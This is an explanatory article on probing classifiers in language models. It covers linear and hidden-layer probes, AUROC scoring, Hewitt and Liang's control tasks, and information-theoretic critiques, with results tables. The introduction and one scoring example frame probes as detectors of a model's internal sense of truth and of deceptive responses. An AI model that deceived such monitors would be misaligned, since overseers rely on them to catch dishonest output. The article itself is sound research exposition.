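# Linear probes in language models, from the control-task critique to truth and deception detection

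## What is a probe, and what was it meant to show?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property of a text, such as a word's part of speech or the truth of a statement, from the numbers inside a neural network. Training the probe does not change the network. Researchers in natural language processing took up the method around 2015, when their systems had begun to work well but nobody could tell what those systems had learned about language. Between 2019 and 2021, critics argued that a probe's score may reflect the probe or its training data more than the network. From late 2022, researchers returned to the method to find out whether a large language model states what it internally treats as true, and by 2026 they were testing probes as deception detectors.

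### What a probe reads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind modern large language models, each layer mixes information from the surrounding text into each token's vector. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

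An activation, or representation, is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. A model with 40 layers that reads 100 tokens produces about 4,000 of them. No programmer assigned meanings to their components, so a researcher can learn very little by looking at the numbers directly. Most early probing work studied an older design, the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word and updates a running vector at each step. The difference hardly matters for probing, because a probe can take any vector as input.

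### How to build one

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's twelfth layer encodes part of speech. She freezes the model's weights, runs it over sentences whose words linguists have already tagged, and stores each word's layer 12 activation with its tag. Then she trains a classifier to predict the tag from the activation, without access to the word itself. She tests the classifier on sentences she held back, and usually repeats the procedure for the other layers.

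The simplest classifier is the linear probe. For an activation h it computes

p = softmax(Ah + b)

where the matrix A has one row per class and b holds one offset per class. Each row is a direction in the space of activations. The score for "noun" is a weighted sum of the components of h, plus an offset, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With only two classes, such as true and false, a single direction w is enough, and the formula shrinks to p = σ(w·h + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights so that the right labels get high probabilities. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that this is a convex problem: the search cannot get stuck in a solution that only looks best from nearby.

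The main alternative has a hidden layer between input and output. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it, without the offsets, as

p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

Here W₁ computes a set of new features from the activation, g sets the negative ones to zero, and W₂ takes weighted sums of the rest. Such a probe can pick up patterns that no single direction captures, but it also has many more weights. For an activation of 1,000 numbers and 45 part-of-speech tags, the linear probe has 45,000 weights, while a probe with 1,000 hidden units has 1,045,000. Much of the later dispute is about what a probe might learn with that many weights.

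Early researchers disagreed mildly about whether probes should be linear. *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017) used a probe with a hidden layer, on the grounds that a non-linear classifier should be able to extract useful information from a good representation. Alain and Bengio preferred linear probes, partly because the last layer of an ordinary classification network is itself a linear classifier.

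### How to score one

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a probe gets right, and it means little without a baseline. If 90% of the statements in a test are true, a probe that always answers "true" is 90% accurate. For detectors, researchers therefore mostly report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one.

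A probe might score ten responses for dishonesty, giving the five dishonest ones 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the five honest ones 0.85, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. There are 25 ways to pair a dishonest response with an honest one, and the dishonest response has the higher score in 20 of them. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, which here is 20/25, or 0.80. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would give 1.

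AUROC involves no threshold, but a detector needs one to raise an alarm. To measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate, we choose what share of honest responses we are willing to flag by mistake, set the threshold to match, and calculate the share of dishonest responses the detector catches. If the ten-response probe may not raise any false alarms, its threshold has to be above 0.85, and it catches two of the five dishonest responses, a recall of 40%. If it may flag one honest response in five, the threshold can drop to just above 0.50, and recall rises to 80%.

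Imagine another probe that gives one honest response the highest score and ranks the other four honest responses below every dishonest one. It also ranks 20 of the 25 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is also 0.80. But its recall is zero if no false alarms are allowed, and 100% at a false-positive rate of one in five. Which of the two probes is better depends on how many false alarms the user can tolerate. On a million honest responses, even a 1% false-positive rate means 10,000 false alarms.

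### From word vectors to sentence encoders

The first probes were trained on word embeddings, not on the internal activations of a running model. An embedding gives each word one fixed vector, computed from the contexts in which the word occurs. In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) trained linear classifiers on embeddings in seven languages to predict part of speech, case, gender, number, tense and some properties of the word's place in the sentence. He compared their accuracy with a baseline that always guessed the most common class and an approximate upper bound that gave each word its most frequent label. He used this upper bound because a word has the same vector in every use, so the present-tense and past-tense "put" are indistinguishable. The better embeddings came close to the upper bound. Köhn concluded that the members of a class sit together in the vector space, because a linear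 classifier divides that space into one convex region per class.

In the same year, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, tested whether word vectors also carry facts about the world. They trained logistic regressions, which are linear probes in the two-class form above, to predict database entries about countries and cities held out of training. On yes-or-no facts about countries, the probes reached 90% accuracy against a baseline of 86%. They did surprisingly well on telephone calling codes, because these codes follow geography. Codes that begin with 2 belong largely to Africa and codes that begin with 4 to western and northern Europe, so a probe can predict much of the code from a vector that carries geography. On countries' numeric ISO codes, which run roughly in alphabetical order, the probe did worse than guessing the average.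 Geography is a confound here, a property that correlates with the labelled one and that the probe may read instead.

Researchers then turned to whole sentences and working networks. Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight (2016) probed the hidden states of a translation system to see whether it had learned syntax, since nobody had built any in. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested whether a single vector for a sentence preserves its length, its words and their order. Alain and Bengio placed a linear probe at every layer of image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many points without disturbing it. In the image network ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% near the output.

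Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) made probing more careful in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, which set ten tasks, from sentence length to the tense of the main verb. They balanced the classes and made sure that no target verb form appeared in both the training and the test sentences, so that a probe could not just learn a list of past-tense verbs. A plain average of word vectors still did very well on tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe can usually get the tense right without finding the main verb. By 2019 Ian Tenney and colleagues had extended probing to a range of syntactic and semantic properties, and John Hewitt and Christopher Manning were looking for entire parse trees in the distances between word vectors.

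### Present, extractable, used

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews this literature and finds that researchers wrote about the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of representations, often without defining these terms. The terms cover three different claims about what a good probe score shows, and each claim needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that someone who knows the activation can predict the property better than someone who does not. In information theory, this means the mutual information between the two is above zero. A network computes each layer from the one before, so a layer as a whole cannot contain more information about the input than the previous layer did. (A single token's vector can gain information, but only from other tokens.) All of the information is already present in the raw text, so showing that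 some of it is present in an activation establishes little. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same picture as a page of raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person facing the lion could not use it.

Their probes measured extractability, or how easily a simple classifier can predict the property from a representation. Extractability can rise from layer to layer while information falls, as happened in ResNet-50. Conneau and colleagues also meant extractability when they took a successful tense probe as a sign that the encoder stores "readable" tense information. But extractability depends on the type of probe and the amount of training data. Hewitt and Liang observe that if a representation loses nothing of its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A linear probe's failure is also ambiguous,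 because a larger probe might find what it missed. Adi and colleagues were careful to claim only that a property is not there in a useful form if no classifier can predict it.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the property to produce its output. No probe score can establish this, because the researcher trains the probe after the model is finished, and the probe doesn't affect what the model does. A property can be extractable without being used. Adi and colleagues found that a probe could predict a sentence's length from a simple average of its word vectors with 45% to 65% accuracy, against a baseline of 20%. Length is extractable here as a by-product of averaging. The more vectors one averages, the more they cancel out, so longer sentences end up with shorter average vectors, and the probe picks this up.

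A network can fail to use a property it encodes, even when the property would help with its task. For example, a logistic regression can predict the correct tense from a translation system's internal vectors with 90% accuracy, even though the system loses part of that information before it produces the translation. Belinkov writes that early work largely assumed that if a probe finds a property, the model uses it. To support that inference, a researcher has to intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

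### Probing a network that has learned nothing

A probe's score may not reflect what a model has learned, because early results suggested that probes can also do well on untrained models. Alain and Bengio noticed that the random, untrained layers of a small digit-recognition network cut their probes' error from 8% to 2%. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) systematically compared probes on trained and untrained models for language tasks.

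They trained LSTMs on several tasks, including translation and language modelling (predicting the next word), and added untrained LSTMs with random weights. They fitted probes with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to all of these LSTMs, for two tasks. The first was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. The second was supertagging, which assigns each word one of 1,327 finer labels that describe its role in the structure of the sentence. They compared the probes with a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent label, and repeated everything with 10% and 1% of the probes' training sentences. The figures below are percentage accuracies for the best trained model and the best recurrent layer of the untrained ones.

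| Probe training data | Tagging: trained | Tagging: untrained | Tagging: lookup table | Supertagging: trained | Supertagging: untrained | Supertagging: lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 97.0 | 93.8 | 89.9 | 93.1 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
| 10% | 96.1 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 90.1 | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 62.0 | 62.3 |

With all the probe's training data, part-of-speech tagging accuracy was 97.0% using the trained language model, 93.8% using a random network and 89.9% using a lookup table. Training the network therefore added only about three points, but someone who saw only the 97.0% would have concluded that the language model had learned a great deal of grammar. With 1% of the data, the gap between the trained and untrained networks grew to 20 points, and the untrained network fell below the lookup table.

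Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising. A random network scrambles its input but keeps most of the information in it, so a probe with enough examples can identify the nearby words and learn which tags go with which combinations. To test this, they trained probes to name the word a few positions away from a given activation. The untrained networks did better than every trained one. The trained networks' lead in tagging therefore cannot come from better information about neighbouring words. Zhang and Bowman conclude that training puts syntactic structure into the activations.

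That seems right, and it justifies the comparison between trained and untrained networks, but it does less to justify the scores themselves. The tags were present in the random network all along, and a million-weight probe trained on tens of thousands of labelled sentences could extract them. The scores therefore depended partly on the size of the probe's training set, which no one had treated as part of the measurement. A researcher with a single trained model and a score of 97% still could not tell how much of that score was due to the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks a year later to measure this.

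## What did control tasks reveal about probes?

Zhang and Bowman had compared the same probe across different networks. Hewitt and Liang instead trained the same kind of probe twice on the same network's activations, once to predict real linguistic labels and once to predict labels they had assigned to words at random. A probe that does nearly as well on the random labels is good at memorising, so its score on the real labels is weaker evidence about the network.

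Stanford NLP's blog post on the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, illustrates the problem with a toy language that has three parts of speech, Q, R and S. Suppose a network's activations separate Q from the rest but not R from S. A probe that used only this feature could not tell R from S. But activations usually also carry the identity of the word, and a probe with enough labelled examples can learn that one word is an R and another an S. It then scores well at separating R from S, even though the network itself does not group words that way.

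### Building a control task

The construction depends on the difference between a word type, which is a word in the abstract, and its tokens, which are its occurrences in a text. To build the control task for part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang go through the vocabulary and draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word type. The type keeps that tag in every sentence, whatever the word is doing there. With a vocabulary of four words, the result might look like this:

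| Word type | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | adverb |
| dogs | plural noun | preposition |
| run | verb in "dogs run", singular noun in "the run ended" | adjective |
| ended | past-tense verb | adverb |

The real tag of "run" depends on context, but the control task labels it an adjective in every sentence. If C is the random table that assigns a tag to each word type, the control task maps a sentence x₁, …, x_T to the labels C(x₁), …, C(x_T). Hewitt and Liang draw the tags in proportion to their frequency in real text, which keeps the overall mix of labels about the same in the control task and the real one.

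The tags have to be random because the network might otherwise already represent the pattern behind them. If every animal word got the tag "preposition", a probe could find a feature for animals in the activations and use it to tag animal words that were not in its training data. When each word's tag is drawn independently, the tag of "dogs" carries no information about the tag of "cats", so a probe has to memorise both. Each word also has to keep the same tag throughout. If every occurrence of "run" got a new random tag, nothing a probe memorised in training would help it on the test set. Every probe would score at chance, and the task would not show which probes are good at memorising.

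On a control task, even a perfect memoriser can only guess the tag of a word that did not occur in training. Its accuracy ceiling is therefore the share of test tokens whose word type occurred in training, plus the share it guesses correctly by chance.

Hewitt and Liang built another control task for dependency edges. A dependency tree links each word to its parent, the word it grammatically depends on. In "the dogs run", the parent of "the" is "dogs" and the parent of "dogs" is "run". The probe has to identify the parent's position in the sentence. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules for its parent: the word itself, the first word, or the last word. If "dogs" gets the last-word rule, its control parent is "run" in "the dogs run" and "home" in "the dogs run home". The task uses rules rather than fixed positions because a position such as 12 doesn't exist in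 a five-word sentence.

### Scores on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested their probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that stacks two LSTM layers on top of a layer of fixed word vectors. They used activations from the first LSTM layer and labelled sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated corpus. The training portion has 39,832 sentences and 950,028 words, according to *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020), which later reran the tagging experiment.

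A linear probe reads one activation at a time, so it cannot score pairs of words. For dependency edges, Hewitt and Liang used the closest counterpart, a bilinear probe, which scores word j as the parent of word i by hⱼᵀAhᵢ. They compared the linear and bilinear probes with probes that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. All figures below are percentages or percentage-point differences, with small discrepancies from rounding.

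| Probe | Tagging: real | Tagging: control | Tagging: selectivity | Edges: real | Edges: control | Edges: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (tagging) or bilinear (edges) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The probe with one hidden layer beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tagging task, but by more than 20 points on the control task. Someone who compared only the real scores would pick the larger probe, even though it can attach arbitrary tags to words almost as accurately as it can find their parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the extra 0.1 points come from the probe's own capacity and not from anything in ELMo.

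The control score undermines the inference from "this probe is very accurate" to "this network has learned parts of speech", but selectivity doesn't measure how much of the probe's accuracy is due to the network. A selectivity of 4.5 does not mean that the probe memorised 92.8 of its 97.3 points. The control task measures what a probe can memorise when it has no alternative, whereas on the real task it can also use any part-of-speech information in the network's representations. Memorising words probably couldn't get it to 97.3%, because Zhang and Bowman's lookup table, which only memorises, reached 89.9%.

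The linear probe's 71.2% is also high for a task with no linguistic content. Accuracy is measured per token, so a probe that has memorised the tags of the most common words gets much of the test right, and a matrix with tens of thousands of weights is large enough to do this. Hewitt and Liang conclude that even linear and bilinear probes have a significant capacity to memorise.

On dependency edges, the probe with one hidden layer was slightly better at following arbitrary rules than at finding real parents. Part of the reason may be that the rules are easy to memorise. Each word has only three possible rules, compared with 45 possible tags, so a blind guess is right about a third of the time. It therefore makes little sense to compare a selectivity of 6.6 on edges with one of 26.0 on tags, and it is safer to compare probes on the same task.

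### Making a probe more selective

Of the several ways Hewitt and Liang tried to constrain a probe, making it much smaller worked best for tagging. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the probe with one hidden layer still reached 97.2% on real tags, but its control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%, which raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Ten hidden units are apparently enough to sort words into parts of speech, while memorizing a long list of unrelated word-tag pairs takes more. The linear probe also became more selective when they forced its weight matrix to work through ten intermediate numbers. It scored 97.0% on real tags and 64.0% on the control task, for a selectivity of 33.0.

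Training on fewer sentences also worked for tagging, which fits Zhang and Bowman's result. A probe can learn a general rule from a few hundred sentences, but it cannot memorise the tags of words it hasn't seen in training. On dependency edges, however, using fewer sentences reduced accuracy on the real task too much. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, did better there. It raised the one-hidden-layer probe's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 while lowering accuracy on the real task by about two points. Only some settings worked, though, and a researcher could not know in advance which ones.

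Surprisingly, dropout, the method researchers used most to constrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity for probes with hidden layers. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. With 40% dropout, the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers fell from 4.2 to 3.4 on tagging, while that of the bilinear probe rose from 6.6 to 16.7. Stopping training early also had little effect on selectivity in tagging.

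A likely reason is that dropout and early stopping are meant to close the gap between training and test accuracy that opens when a classifier memorises quirks of its training examples that don't recur. In a control task, "run" has the same random tag in the training and test sets, so a probe that memorises the tag also gets it right on the test set. A probe can therefore mostly memorise and still show no sign of overfitting on held-out data.

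The control-task critique was aimed not at linear probes but at large probes with hidden layers, which were at least as popular at the time. The most selective probes in the study were linear or bilinear, even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned the others for selectivity, and these simpler probes needed no search for the right settings. But on dependency edges, the tuned probe with two hidden layers was more accurate than the tuned bilinear one, at 92.8% to 91.0%. Hewitt and Liang took this to mean that ELMo's representations contain some information about syntax trees that a bilinear function can't extract. Researchers who use only simple probes will miss such information.

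Hewitt and Liang also checked whether linear probes and probes with a hidden layer make different mistakes. They trained ten of each on part-of-speech tagging and examined the errors by hand. The probes with a hidden layer were better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment", where the corpus treats "rental" as an adjective. But they often tagged singular proper nouns ending in -s as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", an error the linear probes made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe combines separate signals for "plural" and "proper noun", which the linear probe is less able to do. They did not test this, but if they are right, the larger probe sometimes predicts a category that it has constructed from these signals and that ELMo does not itself represent.

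### Which layer represents part of speech?

Researchers often used probes to compare the layers of a network. Several studies had found that probes predict part of speech more accurately from ELMo's first LSTM layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents part of speech better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks and added an untrained LSTM that ran on ELMo's word vectors.

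| Activations from | Linear: real | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: real | One hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

A linear probe on the second layer is 0.6 points less accurate than one on the first, but 5.4 points more selective. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control-task accuracies of 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. Random tags are therefore harder to memorise from the second layer, presumably because word identity is harder to read there.

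In the real task, word identity is an excellent clue to part of speech because most words nearly always have the same tag. A probe on the first layer may have its small lead because word identity is easier to extract from a layer next to the word vectors, not because that layer represents grammar better.

With one hidden layer, a probe gets 97.1% part-of-speech accuracy from the untrained LSTM and 97.0% from ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the second layer learned anything about parts of speech. On the control task, the scores are 95.5% and 88.2%, which means word identity is much easier to exploit in the untrained network. To match the untrained network's part-of-speech accuracy, the probe on ELMo's second layer must use other information that the layer gained from training.

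Selectivity does not prove that the second layer is better, and Stanford NLP says the result "merely reopens the question". Two years later, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) used a more direct method in *Conditional probing*. They gave one linear probe the word's fixed vector together with the activation from the layer under study, and another the same vector with a row of zeros. The difference between their scores is what the layer adds to knowing the word. An ordinary baseline comparison subtracts the score of a probe on the word vector from the score of a probe on the layer, so it penalises a layer for losing information that the word vector could have supplied.

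Hewitt and colleagues measured how much each probe's uncertainty about the tag fell, in bits. In the ordinary comparison, ELMo's first layer scores 0.20 bits and the second 0.16, both on a coarse set of 17 tags and on a finer set for English. When both probes also receive the word vector, the scores are 0.22 and 0.20 on the coarse tags, and 0.21 and 0.20 on the fine ones. The first layer is still ahead, but between half and three quarters of its lead came from information about the word itself. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers, part of speech seems to fade in the later layers under ordinary probing. They found that the information already available in the word vectors fades, while the information that depends on context lasts much deeper into the network.

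The old ranking therefore put the layers in the right order but was misleading about the size of the gap between them. Ranking the layers by selectivity would also have been wrong, because it would have put the second layer first.

### Where the method stops working

Control tasks require the items that receive random labels to appear in both the training and test sets. Word types do, so Belinkov considers the method well suited to properties of words, but finds it less clear how to apply it to properties of sentences. Almost no test sentence also occurs in the training set, so if every sentence gets its own random label, even the best probe can be expected to score only about chance on the control task.

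A researcher could tie the random label to something inside the sentence, such as its main verb, but would have to guess in advance what a probe might memorise. Conneau and colleagues had made such a guess when they kept the target verb forms in their tense test out of the training sentences. For sentence-level properties, Belinkov instead recommends control datasets, where the property has the same value in every example used to train the network itself, so learning it would not help the network during training. This limitation also matters for truth probes, because truth is a property of whole statements.

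Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) raised a more basic objection in *Probing via Prompting*. They wanted a probe that learns as little as possible by itself, so they gave GPT-2 (117 million parameters) a sentence and the word in question, and had it predict the word's part-of-speech tag as the next token. They trained only a prefix, 200 adjustable vectors placed before the input to steer the frozen model towards the task. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression and a probe with hidden layers on activations, and repeated everything on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

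| Probe | Trained GPT-2: real | Trained GPT-2: control | Selectivity | Random GPT-2: real | Random GPT-2: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The two tests of whether a probe does its own learning give contradictory results for the prompt-based probe. On the random network, it barely beats the 12.58% accuracy of always guessing the most common tag, so it seems to learn almost nothing by itself. But on the control task with the trained network, it gets 74.48%, the highest of the three probes, which makes it the least selective.

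Li and colleagues dispute an assumption behind control tasks, that a probe's accuracy on random labels must come from the probe itself because no network can have learned those labels in advance. If that were true, a probe should do about equally well on the control task with any network. But all three probes do much worse on a GPT-2 with random weights than on the pretrained model, and the prompt-based probe's accuracy falls from 74.48% to 7.66%.

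They are right that the assumption is too strong. To look up a word's random tag, a probe first has to recognise the word from its activation, and some representations make that easier than others. Voita and Titov had already found evidence of this in their rerun, which gave the same probe with two hidden layers the same control task on each of ELMo's layers. The probe scored 96.3% on the fixed word vectors, 91.9% on the first LSTM layer and 89.4% on the second. On the word vectors, it did better on the random tags than on the real ones, where it scored 93.7%, because a fixed vector identifies the word perfectly but carries no information about its context.

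Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) make the same assumption in their derivation, which treats the control labels as statistically independent of the representation. Their paper, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defends the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learns the task, which *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) had disputed. The labels are independent only until they are drawn. Once every word has its tag, an activation that identifies the word also identifies the tag. If the labels were still independent of the representation, no probe could do better than guessing, but Hewitt and Liang's linear probe gets 71.2% accuracy on the control task.

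A control score thus depends both on how well the probe can memorise and on how accessible word identity is in the network. When Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's layers, they attributed the second layer's lower control score to the network, not the probe. But when they compared a linear probe with a probe that had a hidden layer, both read the same activations. Word identity was equally accessible to both, so the difference between their control scores, 71.2% and 92.8%, has to come from the probes.

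The prompt-based probe's result is harder to interpret because its prefix changes what GPT-2 computes at every layer. Li and colleagues suggest that the prefix interacts so closely with the trained network that it can use information the network has learned, while a random network provides only noise. If so, the probe's 74.48% comes partly from GPT-2, and a control task cannot separate GPT-2's contribution from the prefix's.

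## Is reading a representation different from learning the task?

Hewitt and Liang assumed that a probe scores high either because the activations encode parts of speech or because the probe has learned to assign them. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues rejected this distinction in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argued that a probe that learns to predict a word's part of speech from an activation is reading information the activation contains, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. Their conclusion follows from their premises, but the argument also implies that nearly every layer of nearly every network, trained or untrained, contains the same information about parts of speech.

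### Probing as a measurement of information

Researchers often describe probing as finding out how much information a representation holds about a property. Pimentel and colleagues take this description literally. Let T be a word's tag and R its activation. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits it takes to state the tag without having seen anything. Sixteen equally common tags would need log₂ 16 = 4 bits. In the English text that Pimentel and colleagues used, some tags are much more common than others, and the entropy is 3.61 bits. The conditional entropy H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once we have seen the activation, and the mutual information is the difference between the two:

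I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Nobody can calculate H(T|R) directly, because it depends on the true probability p(t|r) of each tag given each activation. A trained probe supplies an estimate, q(t|r). Its cross-entropy H_q(T|R) is the average of −log₂ q(t|r) for the correct tags, so a probe that gives the right tag a probability of 1/2 scores 1 bit, and one that gives it 1/8 scores 3 bits. Multiplying and dividing by p(t|r) inside the logarithm splits the cross-entropy in two:

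H_q(T|R) = −E[log₂ p(t|r)] + E[log₂ (p(t|r) / q(t|r))] = H(T|R) + KL(p‖q)

Here E is the average over real text. The last term, the KL divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero if they match and never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least as large as H(T|R), and therefore

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

Every probe thus gives a lower bound on the information in the activation. Pimentel and colleagues' best English probe on BERT, the transformer that RoBERTa refines, had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so BERT's activations contain at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits about the tag. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.60 bits would give a valid but looser bound of 3.01 bits. Apart from sampling error in the test set, the bound holds for a probe of any size, because no classifier can predict the tag better than the activation allows.

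On this view, Hewitt and Liang drew a false distinction between reading a representation and learning the task. A probe learns the task by bringing its predicted distribution q closer to the true distribution p, which also improves its estimate of the information in the representation R.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity penalises probes for memorising well, even though learning a language takes a great deal of memorising. Hewitt and Liang had worried that their larger probe mistook names such as "Systems" for plurals. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe made fewer mistakes overall, so it gives a less misleading picture. This reply is weak, because overall accuracy doesn't show whether the network or the probe constructed the category. But if probing means estimating mutual information,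 that distinction doesn't matter, because mutual information ignores how much work the extraction takes.

### Why the information is nearly always present

Processing never adds information, so I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S), where S is the sentence. This is the data-processing inequality. Suppose also that different sentences always produce different activations. Then it is possible in principle to work back from the activations to the sentence, and the same inequality, applied in that direction, gives I(T;S) ≤ I(T;R). Both can hold only if

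I(T;R) = I(T;S)

A researcher knows before training a probe that the activations contain exactly as much information about the tag as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues call this result cynical, and it does make the search for syntax in activations look pointless. Hewitt and colleagues give the extreme example of replacing each sentence with a unique integer, which has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation of the sentence.

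Pimentel and colleagues thought it safe to assume that different sentences produce different activations. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so a coincidence would be extraordinarily unlikely, at least if we ignore the limited precision of real computers. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that transformer language models map different inputs to different representations, and that training preserves this property. They found no collisions in billions of tests on six models, and they built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from the activations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) restates the theorem for decoder-only models, which read text from left to right, and there it holds with probability 1 if the initial weights are random.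 In such a model an activation depends only on the text up to its own token, so only that text can be recovered from it.

We therefore learn little from the claim that a representation contains information about a property. The claim is true of any property that can be predicted from the text, in untrained networks as well as trained ones, which fits Zhang and Bowman's success in tagging words from randomly initialized LSTMs. It is false only when the representation loses the necessary information, as a fixed word vector loses the context. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the hidden states determine the input, and that the remaining difficulty is computing it efficiently.

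### Subtracting what the word reveals

If the total is known in advance, a researcher might still ask how much of it comes from context. Pimentel and colleagues define a control function c, which strips information from the activation before the probe reads it. Theirs recovers the word from its activation, discards the context and looks up a fixed vector for the word. The gain is

G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R))

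or the number of bits that the activation holds about the tag beyond what the word alone reveals. Since c is a function of R, the data-processing inequality rules out a negative gain. To estimate it, they train one probe on the activations and another on the fixed vectors, and subtract one cross-entropy from the other.

They tested multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes of varying size and kept the one that did best on validation data. They used two kinds of fixed vectors: fastText embeddings, which already reflect the contexts in which a word occurs, and one-hot vectors, which only identify the word and leave the probe to learn anything more. The table gives the uncertainty about part of speech, in bits, for four of the languages.

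| Language | Tag entropy | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Left with one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and the largest gain, in Korean, was 8.8% of the tag entropy. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that part of speech is a poor test of what a network does with context, because few words are ambiguous. They also tried dependency labelling, where the probe receives two linked words and names the relation between them, such as subject or object. BERT beat fastText on this task in every language. The largest gain, in English, was only 12% of the entropy, but it cut the remaining uncertainty by more than half, from 1.00 to 0.45 bits.

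BERT's gains over fastText on part of speech are negative in Basque and Turkish, which should be impossible. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, which made the probes on BERT miss more of the available information than the probes on fastText did. The two controls, fastText and one-hot vectors, both identify the word, so they contain the same information about its tag, and BERT's gain over each should be the same. In Basque it is −2% over fastText and +14% over one-hot vectors. The difference must come from how easily a probe can learn the tags from each kind of vector with about 73,000 Basque training words, so the experiment was measuring extractability, although it was meant to estimate information.

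Perfect probes would not have helped either, because the gain would then equal I(T;S|W), the information about the label T that the whole sentence S adds to the word W. That quantity depends on the language, such as Basque or English, and not on BERT. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and urge researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously, though they did not attempt a definition themselves.

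### Where the distinction comes back

Zhu and Rudzicz defended Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy by rearranging the same equation:

H_q(T|R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q)

The labels fix H(T), so a probe's cross-entropy can be low either because I(T;R) is high, meaning the representation contains a lot of information about the labels, or because the KL divergence is low, meaning the probe has learned the mapping well.

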